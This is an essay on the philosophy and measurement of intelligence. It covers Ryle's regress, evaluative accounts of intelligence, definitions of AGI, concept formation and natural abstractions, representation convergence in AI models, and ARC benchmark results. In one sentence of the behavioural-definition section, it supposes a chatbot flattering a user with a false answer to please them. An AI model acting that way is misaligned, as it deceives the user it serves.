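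Chollet's objection is strong against any single benchmark but weakens as the range of tasks grows. It is strongest when developers had many similar examples to train on, and weakest when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. But if general intelligence is only the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it, how a system got that ability does not matter. By that definition, today's best models clearly have a good deal of general intelligence.

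"Human-level" is harder to defend than "general", because it suggests a single line that a system crosses, while models are far above people on some tasks and below them on others. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored 41% against a standard set by human professionals. Different professionals did different projects, though, and one person who attempted them all might do worse than the model. Whether Fable 5.2 has reached human level on this index therefore depends on whether we compare it with one person or with a whole workforce.

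In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, covers ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with long-term memory the most serious gap.

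The ten separate scores are more useful than their total. A system that matched an educated adult on nine abilities but could not form lasting memories would score 90%, yet as an employee it would have to relearn the job every day. Equal weights are simple, but they allow other strengths to offset a lack of memory in the total, even though those strengths can't replace memory for many purposes.

The ten abilities are also human categories, and language models' scores did not divide into the four that Ilić and Gignac tried. A human list is the right one for finding out how closely an AI system matches an educated adult, but an AI system could have a strength that no human shares and gain no points for it.

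## Is calling something intelligent a value judgement?

Anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which abilities are worth including. Some philosophers think these value judgements are unavoidable because they are part of what "intelligent" means. On their view, when we call a chess move intelligent, we are saying that the player did something well, not reporting how much of some inner quantity the player has.

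### Ryle on acting intelligently

The best-known source of this view is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that every intelligent act is two acts, first thinking about what to do and then doing it. He argued that a clown who trips on purpose does one thing skilfully. The audience admires the fall itself, which the clown has rehearsed and performs at the right moment, where the children can see it. The legend is tempting because clumsy people trip in much the same way, so the clown's cleverness seems to lie in some hidden thinking behind the fall. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle had compared intelligence to tidiness, since a room can be tidy without containing an extra piece of furniture.

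His main argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person has first considered a suitable rule, and has done so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act, and people can do it well or badly. A man who sees somebody drowning and calls a recipe to mind has done it badly.
3. To consider the right rule intelligently, he must therefore first consider another rule, about which rules suit the situation.
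4. He must consider that rule intelligently too, which requires yet another rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could ever begin. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

The same gap appears between knowing a rule and applying it. A good chess player could teach a poor one to recite every maxim of the game, and the poor player might still play stupidly because he doesn't see when each one applies.

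The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the main replies to the regress argument. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that we often use knowledge without thinking about it, as when someone automatically turns a doorknob on the way out. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that only intentional acts require know-how. When a driver brakes at a red light, the thought that the light is red may just occur to her, so she needs no further thought to guide it. But Brian Weatherson's work suggests a way to revive the regress, because things we do unintentionally, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing, can still be intelligent.

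Perhaps an unconscious mechanism applies the rules for us. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney objects that this leaves the mechanism's success unexplained. That is fair if the explanation says only that the mechanism picks the right rule. But a chess program finds good moves through millions of additions and comparisons, none of which takes any judgement. A regress ends once it reaches steps that need no intelligence. Ryle's argument therefore shows that intelligence can't always come from an earlier intelligent act, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of hidden causes. It doesn't affect Arthur Jensen's proposal that g reflects the speed of mental operations, because speed is not an act of thinking.

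Ryle holds that intelligence consists of dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain conditions. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's-eye. To find out whether this was skill or luck, we watch his next few shots, see whether he adjusts for the wind, and listen to the advice he gives his neighbour. To count as intelligent, he must also be ready to correct his mistakes. A good clock keeps time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle would call neither intelligent, because neither tries to get things right.

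Some dispositions always show up in the same way. Brittle glass, for example, breaks when something hits it, so one kind of test is enough. Intelligence shows up in ways that Ryle called "indefinitely heterogeneous", which is a good reason to distrust any single task as a test of it, but a weaker reason to distrust a score based on many tasks.

### From "evaluative" to "no scale"

In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Tim Crane argues that "intelligent", like "moral" and "rational", is a word for evaluating what people think and do. People who think unintelligently are still thinking, so psychologists can study thinking and other cognitive capacities. But Crane denies that intelligence is a further thing whose hidden nature they could discover. He also denies that people, animals and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and he rejects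 the idea of superintelligence for the same reason.

Crane's example is emotional intelligence. Somebody who is poor at mathematics and logic may understand other people very well, and whether we call her emotionally intelligent depends heavily on context. He thinks that psychologists who reserve "intelligence" for what IQ tests measure are stipulating a narrow meaning for the word.

The fact that "intelligent" is an evaluative word does not by itself show that intelligence has no hidden nature. "Fertile" is evaluative too, since fertile soil is soil that is good for growing things, yet chemists discovered much of what makes soil fertile, including its nitrogen, and farmers can measure it. To conclude that there is no scale of intelligence, Crane also needs the premise that our standards for intelligence vary with the context and that no single standard combines them. Acid soil, for example,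 suits blueberries but is bad for cabbages, so we can't use acidity to judge which of two fields is better until we know what the farmer wants to grow. If intelligence is like that, it lacks a single scale mainly because the standards vary, rather than because they are standards of value.

An evaluative account of intelligence can even include comparison. *Street Smarts* (Curry 2021) draws on Ryle and proposes that being intelligent, in the everyday sense, means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter considers worth solving. A chess coach might then rank Magnus Carlsen above a nurse, and a hospital manager might rank the nurse above Carlsen. Each ranking is relative to somebody's interests but could still be wrong, for instance if the manager had overlooked the nurse's mistakes.

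People can be mistaken about who is intelligent. If a drunk player stumbles on a brilliant move, spectators may think him clever, but his next few moves will probably show that they were wrong. This possibility of error counts against the comparison with beauty in Aeon's *why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder*, which treats intelligence as a way of perceiving characteristics we value in other people.

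### Health and poverty

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. When we call an act cruel, for example, we condemn it and also report that somebody caused suffering, whereas "good" is a thin concept because we can use it to praise something without saying much about what the thing is like. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, classify intelligence as thick, along with health and well-being. They argue that deciding where a thick concept's boundaries lie and how to measure it requires value judgements.

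Those judgements need not prevent measurement. Poverty is a value-laden idea, since calling people poor suggests that they have less than anyone should. The European Union's statisticians usually set the poverty line at 60% of a country's median income, while the World Bank uses a fixed sum per day. If everyone's income doubled and prices stayed the same, poverty would fall under the World Bank's measure but stay the same under the EU's. To choose between the measures, we have to decide whether it matters more that people have enough or that they don't fall far behind others. Once we have chosen, though, people with different values can count the poor and get the same answer.

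Health economists put very different conditions on one scale. They might ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with constant back pain. An answer of eight gives life with back pain a value of 0.8. By averaging many such answers, economists can compare back pain with deafness, although the two have no common cause. Researchers could build a scale of intelligence in a similar way, by asking people how much they value memory, tact and mathematical skill. The scale would depend on whom they asked, but it would not require intelligence to have a hidden nature.

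The example of health also shows how Crane's conclusion may be partly right. We judge the health of a trout or a person by what members of its species need to do. We can rank trout by health, or people, but we have no use for a ranking that includes both. If intelligence is similar, Crane's argument gives us little reason to doubt psychologists' comparisons between people, but much more reason to doubt a single scale that runs from bacteria to people.

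### Values in definitions of AGI

Someone who wants AI to do human work can reply that human standards are the right ones for judging it. That is a reasonable choice for many purposes, but it doesn't settle which human activities should count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare several definitions and tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or closely related ideas, which choose differently:

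| Definition or test | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| Nils Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do |
| Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's "Modern Turing Test" | Turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months |
| Steve Wozniak's coffee test | Go into an average American home and make coffee |

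A program that traded shares brilliantly could pass the Modern Turing Test even if it couldn't do a physical task such as finding a kettle. Even definitions that start out neutral involve choices about which abilities matter. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, sets out to give researchers a common language for measuring progress. But it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, and argues that benchmarks should reflect things people value besides money.

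Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when researchers present these value judgements as purely technical, though they do not regard the judgements themselves as mistakes. They want more people to have a say in them. Their case is clearest for OpenAI's definition, which mentions economic value. It is weaker for the exclusion of physical tasks, which a researcher might leave out simply because robots are expensive to test. Even then, the omission could influence what companies build.

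Conflicting values do not fully explain why people lack an agreed definition of intelligence, because some of the disagreement is about facts. Two psychologists could value the same abilities and still disagree about whether a single cause explains why those abilities are correlated.

### What the tests test

One way to keep values out is to define intelligence by the tests. The American psychologist Edwin Boring did this in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), where he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a starting point. He accepted that the word's everyday meaning is much broader, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and expected later research to extend the definition. Critics have since used the remark to argue that intelligence testing is circular.

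The tests were publicly controversial at the time. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had warned readers not to think of an intelligence test as a measure like a ruler or scales. He wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules of chlorine. Boring's definition is more modest than the claim Lippmann was attacking, because it applies only to people who have taken the tests.

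Many people nevertheless took the scores as a judgement on the nation, and were alarmed when army psychologists reported that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring explained that scores usually stop rising at about that age, much as people stop growing taller at about twenty, and that skill and knowledge presumably go on increasing throughout adult life. He added that some competent army surgeons had scored low.

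Boring's definition still depends partly on values, because somebody has to decide which tests are intelligence tests. He went on to compare intelligence to power, and special abilities to the machines that use it. This makes intelligence a cause of good scores. His definition cannot support that claim, which needs evidence beyond the scores themselves.

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces what people have justified with the concept of intelligence and related ideas such as reason. Aristotle argued that those who lack reason are slaves by nature. European colonisers claimed that the peoples they conquered were mentally unfit to govern themselves. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and argued that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior. In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed a test solely to identify children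 who needed special education. American psychologists who supported eugenics then adapted tests like his to rank everyone.

During the First World War, the US Army gave such tests to 1.75 million people. Carl Brigham used the results in a 1923 book that ranked what he called the Nordic race highest and Black Americans lowest. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as Nazism was gaining strength. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis.

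Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and accepts that this history does not discredit all mental testing. But the history does show how easily people treat a ranking of scores as a ranking of human worth. Brigham's retraction also counts against the idea that claims about intelligence are only value judgements. His offensive conclusions were also baseless, and he could admit that without changing his values.

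### A definition based on behaviour

Given all this, scientists might do better to drop the word. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, feels the appeal of that idea but thinks the concept can still be useful. It should not favour any species, any kind of origin (biological or artificial) or any particular mechanism. It should also do some work that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already do, and stay reasonably close to the way scientists use the word. He proposes that a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

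- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in light of past experience.

A program that only recognises objects in pictures lacks generality. The desert ant's way of finding home is clearly goal-directed, but it is not very general either.

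In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural definitions of intelligence by imagining a machine with an enormous table listing a sensible response to every possible input. It would behave as intelligently as a person just by looking up the answers. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that he is offering signs of intelligence, not a strict definition. The second reply is better, because a sign can be useful even if it would give the wrong answer in an imaginary case.

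The word "appropriate" appears in all four conditions, so the definition still evaluates behaviour, but it can judge that behaviour by the system's own goals. An ant that gets home has behaved appropriately for an ant, whether or not anyone admires it. The goals of an AI system are harder to identify. A chatbot that flatters a user with a false answer behaves appropriately if its goal is to please, but not if its goal is to inform.

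Generality and flexibility come in degrees, and Coelho Mollo would set a rough threshold below which scientists don't call a system intelligent. Some systems can be ranked against each other, but not all, since one may be more general and another more flexible.

### Does intelligence belong to the agent?

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, agree with Ryle that intelligence is a disposition, which they take to be a disposition to perform tasks successfully. But they argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include other people, language and technology. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket. The battery can produce a current and the wire can carry it, but only all three together are disposed to light a bulb. Because an agent's performance generally changes with its context, they conclude that the agent alone lacks the disposition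 to succeed. They infer that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that different agents' intelligence is incommensurable.

The example of the bulb doesn't support that last conclusion. Engineers can compare two batteries by putting each into the same circuit, and a hospital can compare a nurse and a trainee by watching both on the same ward. Suppose the nurse spots 90% of emergencies on her own ward and 60% on an unfamiliar one, while the trainee spots 50% and 20% on the same two wards. Both do worse on the second ward, but the nurse is 40 points ahead on each, so it is reasonable to credit her rather than the ward for that lead. If the trainee had instead spotted 70% on the second ward because she trained there, we could only rank the two ward by ward.

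How much intelligence is a property of the agent, rather than of the context, depends partly on how often a change of context reverses how agents rank. The positive correlations between mental tests are only limited evidence about this, because people take the tests in similar settings.

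## Do the abstractions a mind forms depend on its ends?

A banker and a poet notice different things partly because they want different things, so they may also form different concepts. If a mind's concepts depend on its ends, skill with abstractions may not be a single skill that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. But if any good learner would arrive at much the same concepts because of how the world is, one test of that skill could apply to all three.

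### Forming, grasping and applying a concept

A girl borrows a coin from her brother, her mother borrows sugar from a neighbour, and a friend who has mended the girl's bicycle says "you owe me one". The girl forms the concept of a debt when she sees that in each case somebody received something and now ought to give something back. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) lists features that developmental psychologists associate with abstraction, including finding what experiences have in common, discarding information, and applying the result to new cases. The girl discards the differences between coins, sugar and repairs, as well as the date of each loan, which a bank would keep.

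A person grasps the concept of debt when she knows what follows from it. She knows, for instance, that a lender can forgive a debt but a borrower can't, and that if she owes her brother five coins and he owes her three, she can settle up by paying him two. A parrot that said "debt" when it saw an IOU would understand none of this.

She applies the concept when she decides whether a new case is a debt. A bank loan is an easy case. Whether she owes her grandmother anything for a birthday present is harder to decide. Programmers talk of "technical debt" when they take a shortcut that will mean extra work for them later. It has no lender, though it has something like interest.

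Immanuel Kant argued that no set of rules could settle all such cases. In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he points out that instructions for applying a rule would have to be another rule. The girl would then have to judge whether that rule applied, and a third rule would raise the same problem. Kant concluded that judgement is a "peculiar talent" that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician may know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still not see that a patient falls under one. Examples sharpen judgement, but Kant thought they also tempt people to use rules as formulas, without understanding them in general.

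Ryle's regress about intelligent action has the same form, and the same reply works here. The last step in applying a concept could be mechanical and so need no further rule.

### The argument from ends

Every case has far more features than a mind can keep, so forming a concept means dropping most of them. The cases themselves don't seem to determine which ones to drop. Presumably a feature is worth keeping if it helps with something the mind is trying to do. A mind with different ends would then keep different features and form different concepts.

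Debt is a good example of how the abstractions people form depend on their ends. A bank that wants its money back keeps track of the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income. Two friends who want to stay friends may remember only whose turn it is to pay. Until 2019, companies that followed international accounting standards could leave many leases off their balance sheets. New rules then required them to list most leases as liabilities, much like loans, so that investors could see what a company had committed to pay.

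The surprising step is that the cases don't mark which features to drop, since a mortgage and an IOU seem more alike than either is like a birthday present. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that simply counting shared properties would not give this result. Treat each property as the class of things that have it. With three things, each class either includes or leaves out each of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes:

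| Class | Mortgage | IOU | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes |

Classes that contain both the mortgage and the IOU can differ only in whether they contain the present, so there are exactly two, classes 5 and 8. Likewise, the mortgage and the present share two classes (6 and 8), as do the IOU and the present (7 and 8). With n things, any pair shares 2^(n−2) classes. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, the ugly duckling is as similar to any other duckling as two ordinary ducklings are to each other.

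To make the mortgage and the IOU more like each other than like the present, some classes have to count for more. Suppose class 5, things that somebody has to repay, counts five times as much as each of the others. The mortgage and the IOU then have a similarity of 5 + 1 = 6, while each has a similarity of 2 to the present. Someone who cared mainly about friendship might give the extra weight to class 7 instead, since IOUs and presents both pass between friends.

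Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, raised a related problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call a thing "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two statements predict different colors for an emerald first dug up in 2051.

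The date in the definition of "grue" isn't a good reason to reject it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where a bleen thing is blue if somebody examines it before 2050 and green otherwise, would have to define our word "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". They would think our word was the one with a date in it. Goodman answered that we should trust "green" because people have long used it in predictions, but that doesn't explain why this habit works.

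### Purposes, simplicity and causes

Watanabe's theorem gives every class equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch theorem gives every problem equal weight. A mind that did the same could learn nothing, so a mind that learns must give some classes more weight than others. Its purposes could explain those weights, but there are other possible explanations.

A mind's purposes can't fully determine which concepts serve it best, because they don't make predictions come true. A jeweller who hopes to sell blue emeralds in 2051 gains nothing by thinking of her stock as grue, since the new stones will be green whatever she wants. Her ends may explain why she thinks about the colour of emeralds, but they don't explain why "green" is a better concept than "grue" for predicting it. A thief, a geologist and a painter have different ends, but they would all predict better with "green" too.

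A mind could also choose the simplest concept, meaning the one with the shortest definition, but the length of a definition depends on the language, just as the complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. "Green" has a shorter definition than "grue" in our language but a longer one in a language whose basic terms are "grue" and "bleen".

Causal structure gives a better reason to prefer "green" to "grue". An emerald is green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and these don't depend on when somebody first looks at it. A light meter can sort green stones from blue ones, but a device that sorted grue stones from bleen ones would also need a clock. A sceptic could redefine "chromium" in the same way as "grue", so this argument won't convince someone who doubts all our concepts at once, but it is a good one for anyone who already accepts some science.

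But causes often support several ways of sorting the same things. A botanist calls a tomato a fruit because it grows from a flower and holds the seeds, while a cook calls it a vegetable because it isn't very sweet and goes well with onions. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to choose between these groupings, since the law put a duty on imported vegetables but not on fruit, and it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables. Both groupings follow real differences between plants. People's ends determined which grouping they used, but didn't create those differences.

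### Categories made up for a goal

In 1983 the American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reported experiments on what he called ad hoc categories, which people form when none of their usual categories fits their purpose. One example is things to take from your home in a fire. Children, pets, photographs and jewellery have little else in common. Barsalou compared ad hoc categories with common ones, such as fruit and furniture.

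People who saw only a list of members could easily name a common category but often struggled to name an ad hoc one. A short story that supplied the goal made the ad hoc category much easier to identify. Yet ad hoc categories had better and worse examples, just as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and people agreed on which examples were better roughly as much as they did for common categories.

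In 1985 Barsalou studied what makes something a good example of its category. In common categories, it depended strongly on how closely the thing resembled other members, but in categories based on goals, resemblance hardly mattered once he had controlled for how well the thing served the goal and how often people had come across it in that role. The ideal food to eat on a diet, for example, would have no calories, although most diet foods have some.

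These results show that people can build a category around a goal within moments, even when its members look nothing alike. But they built it from concepts they already had. Someone who decides to save the photographs from a fire must already know what a photograph is.

An experiment Barsalou published in 1982 bears more directly on such ready-made concepts. People read a sentence about an object, then judged as fast as they could whether the object had a certain property. They were equally quick to confirm that a skunk smells whether or not the sentence had to do with smell. But they were quicker to confirm that a person can walk on a roof after reading about a roof that creaked under a repairman's weight. Some features seem to come to mind whatever a person is doing, and others only when the situation calls for them. If so, goals affect part of what people think of when they use a concept,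 but leave a stable core. That core could still reflect older and more widely shared ends, such as avoiding skunks.

### Concepts that any mind might share

The opposing view starts from natural kinds, such as gold. Gold atoms have 79 protons, which helps to explain gold's density, colour and resistance to rust. Anyone who groups things by their number of protons can apply what she learns from one piece of gold to the next, whether she wants to make rings or circuit boards.

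John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, extends this idea well beyond chemistry. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant to distant things is much smaller than a full description of the system. A box of gas, for instance, contains an enormous number of molecules, but we usually need only its temperature, pressure and volume to predict its effects on other things. The second is that such summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and the third is that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

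Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts are bound to translate from one mind to another. Imagine that a lender keeps a ledger and a borrower keeps a diary. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both books, but they may explain them by different hidden variables. Alice explains them by the amount owed. Her variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

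- mediation: once Alice knows the amount, neither book gives her any more information about the other
- redundancy: she can work out the amount from either book alone.

Bob's variable only has to meet the first condition. If it does, it contains all the information that the two books share. That includes the amount owed, because you can learn it from either book. So anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the amount, even if Bob has never heard of debt and thinks he is measuring the strength of a curse.

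Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use the whole ledger or the whole diary as his variable, since each trivially meets the first condition. Alice's concept is guaranteed to translate into both only if she can work it out from either book alone, which is the redundancy condition. The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

The theorem still allows a mind's ends to affect which abstractions it forms, in two ways. First, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same things and divide the world into the same parts, but if Bob has no interest in ledgers, he might never try to predict them. Second, it covers only concepts that at least roughly meet the conditions. The amount of a debt may meet them, but it is hard to think of two separate observations that would each reveal whether the debt was fair.

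Wentworth thinks that values influence which concepts a mind picks from the available set, but not which concepts are in the set. In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he agrees that an alien who cared about nothing on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree, and that islanders near the equator may never need the concept of snow. He also thinks that the set has gaps, so that no natural concept is almost but not quite the same as "tree". His evidence is that people can learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if every slight variation were a possible meaning.

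One critic in that discussion replies that people in the same surroundings form very different concepts when their jobs or tools differ. Traditional navigators in the Pacific kept track of a voyage by picturing a third island, off their route, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators found the anthropologists' maps extremely hard to understand. This is good evidence that experts can find each other's concepts hard to learn, but weaker evidence against Wentworth, because both methods track the boat's position and researchers eventually worked out how the older one translates into the newer.

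Another comment makes a stronger point by comparing concepts with compressed files. The best way to compress a file without losing anything doesn't depend on what anybody wants, but when something has to be lost, the best choice depends on what the user can do without. A mind with limited memory has to lose a great deal, even from the summaries Wentworth has in mind, so its ends will affect what it keeps. They matter more when the limit is tighter. With room for only one fact about each loan, a bank might keep the amount and a friend might keep the name, but if they had room for ten, each would probably keep both.

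Debt is a further complication because, unlike a tree, it exists only through human purposes. Yet once millions of people act on their debts, an outside observer needs the concept to predict who will sell a house or close a factory. The commenter who compared concepts with compressed files argues that any concept becomes important for predicting what happens elsewhere if enough influential agents use it, and Wentworth agrees. A concept that exists only because of human ends can therefore still be worth learning for a mind with other ends.

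### Do AI models arrive at the same concepts?

Researchers can test the idea that different learners converge by looking inside AI models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the internal representations of AI models become more alike as the models improve, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and better models get closer to its structure.

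A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model a set of pictures and the language model the matching texts. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures whose points are nearest, do the same for its text, and count how many of the ten match. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023). Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points, including the distances between them.

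Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can make two models look alike. Some similarity scores rise when models use longer lists of numbers to represent each input, even if the models have nothing in common. Models with more layers also offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match improves by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their texts, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

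After this correction, one widely used measure of the whole arrangement no longer rose steadily with a language model's ability. Its correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As models improve, they become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things. Two models might both place "loan" next to "mortgage" and "overdraft", for example, but differ in how far they place all three from "giraffe". Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

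Some evidence also points to deeper agreement. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes how Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different models without matched examples. That would be very hard if the models shared only scattered neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that measures of neighbourhoods and measures of whole arrangements differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

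Models that treat the same things as similar may also form the same categories, since sorting things into kinds depends mostly on which things are similar. But the models in these tests learned from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. Those choices reflected human ends, so agreement between the models doesn't show that a learner with different ends and different data would agree with them.

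The goal of training seems to matter as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably when the same sort of model is retrained from scratch. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that two models represent the same thing. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider how the models use those structures. The evidence so far supports a good deal of convergence among learners with similar data, which is less than Wentworth's hypothesis needs but more than one would expect if each end produced its own concepts.

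### Chollet's measure of learning

If minds can share concepts, one could try to rank them by how quickly they pick up new ones. François Chollet proposed a measure of this kind in 2019. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much it has practised. In simplified form, each task in the range contributes

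value of the task × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the score is the average over all the tasks. The difficulty is greater when the new situations differ more from the ones the learner practised on.

Suppose three people learn to keep accounts equally well, and the task has a value of 1 and a difficulty of 10. Ann starts with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needs 3 units of practice, so she scores 10/(2 + 3) = 2. Ben starts with the same knowledge but needs 18 units of practice, so he scores 10/(2 + 18) = 0.5. Cara needs only 3 units of practice, but she starts with 17 units of knowledge because she used to work in a bank. The measure gives her no credit for that knowledge, so she also scores 10/(17 + 3) = 0.5.

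This deals well with a machine that is good at a task only because its developers gave it millions of examples. But somebody still has to choose the range of tasks and decide how much weight to give each. Ann might come last if the tasks were songs. Chollet accepts this, and chose a range close to human abilities so that people and machines could take the same test.

That test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in each pair the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to remove the highest and lowest objects. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count, and simple geometry.

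A later version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of short games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. When the test appeared in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World, although people could solve all the games. That changed within months. These are some of the latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the organisation that runs the tests:

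| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

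The last two models solve nearly all the original puzzles and almost none of the games. The games may be harder, but scores on the original puzzles are clearly a poor predictor of scores on the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines one of the first high scores in detail. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In one run with the second set-up, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who finished the level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public.

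The number of actions is a fair measure of experience within a game, so Astra beats most people on that part of Chollet's formula. But that count doesn't measure prior knowledge, and Astra may have been more like Cara than Ann, because its training covered far more material than any person could read or play. ARC Prize calls the result major progress but not proof of artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and goals that their designers chose.

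### Do the models use the intended abstractions?

A solver can get an ARC puzzle right without using the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has spent several years studying how often this happens. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and thinks researchers lack good ways to measure it.

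*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, used 480 simple puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers asked three models for the finished grid and the rule behind it, then compared the models' rules with the rules people gave. OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the grids right when it received the puzzles as text, and people got 73% right. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people.

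In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Both rules fitted every demonstration, just as "green" and "grue" both fitted the emeralds, but Gemini's rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid. People preferred the intended rule because they expect objects and positions to matter, and the designers had relied on that expectation.

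The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they received the colours as digits while people saw pictures. Nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they saw digits. The figure for people is also uncertain, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. But a rule that depends on arbitrary colour codes will fail when the codes change, so it is a worse abstraction for nearly any purpose beyond the puzzle.

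When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of text, the models had the opposite problem, that of Kant's physician, who understands the rule but stumbles when he applies it. When o3 could also write and run code, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%.

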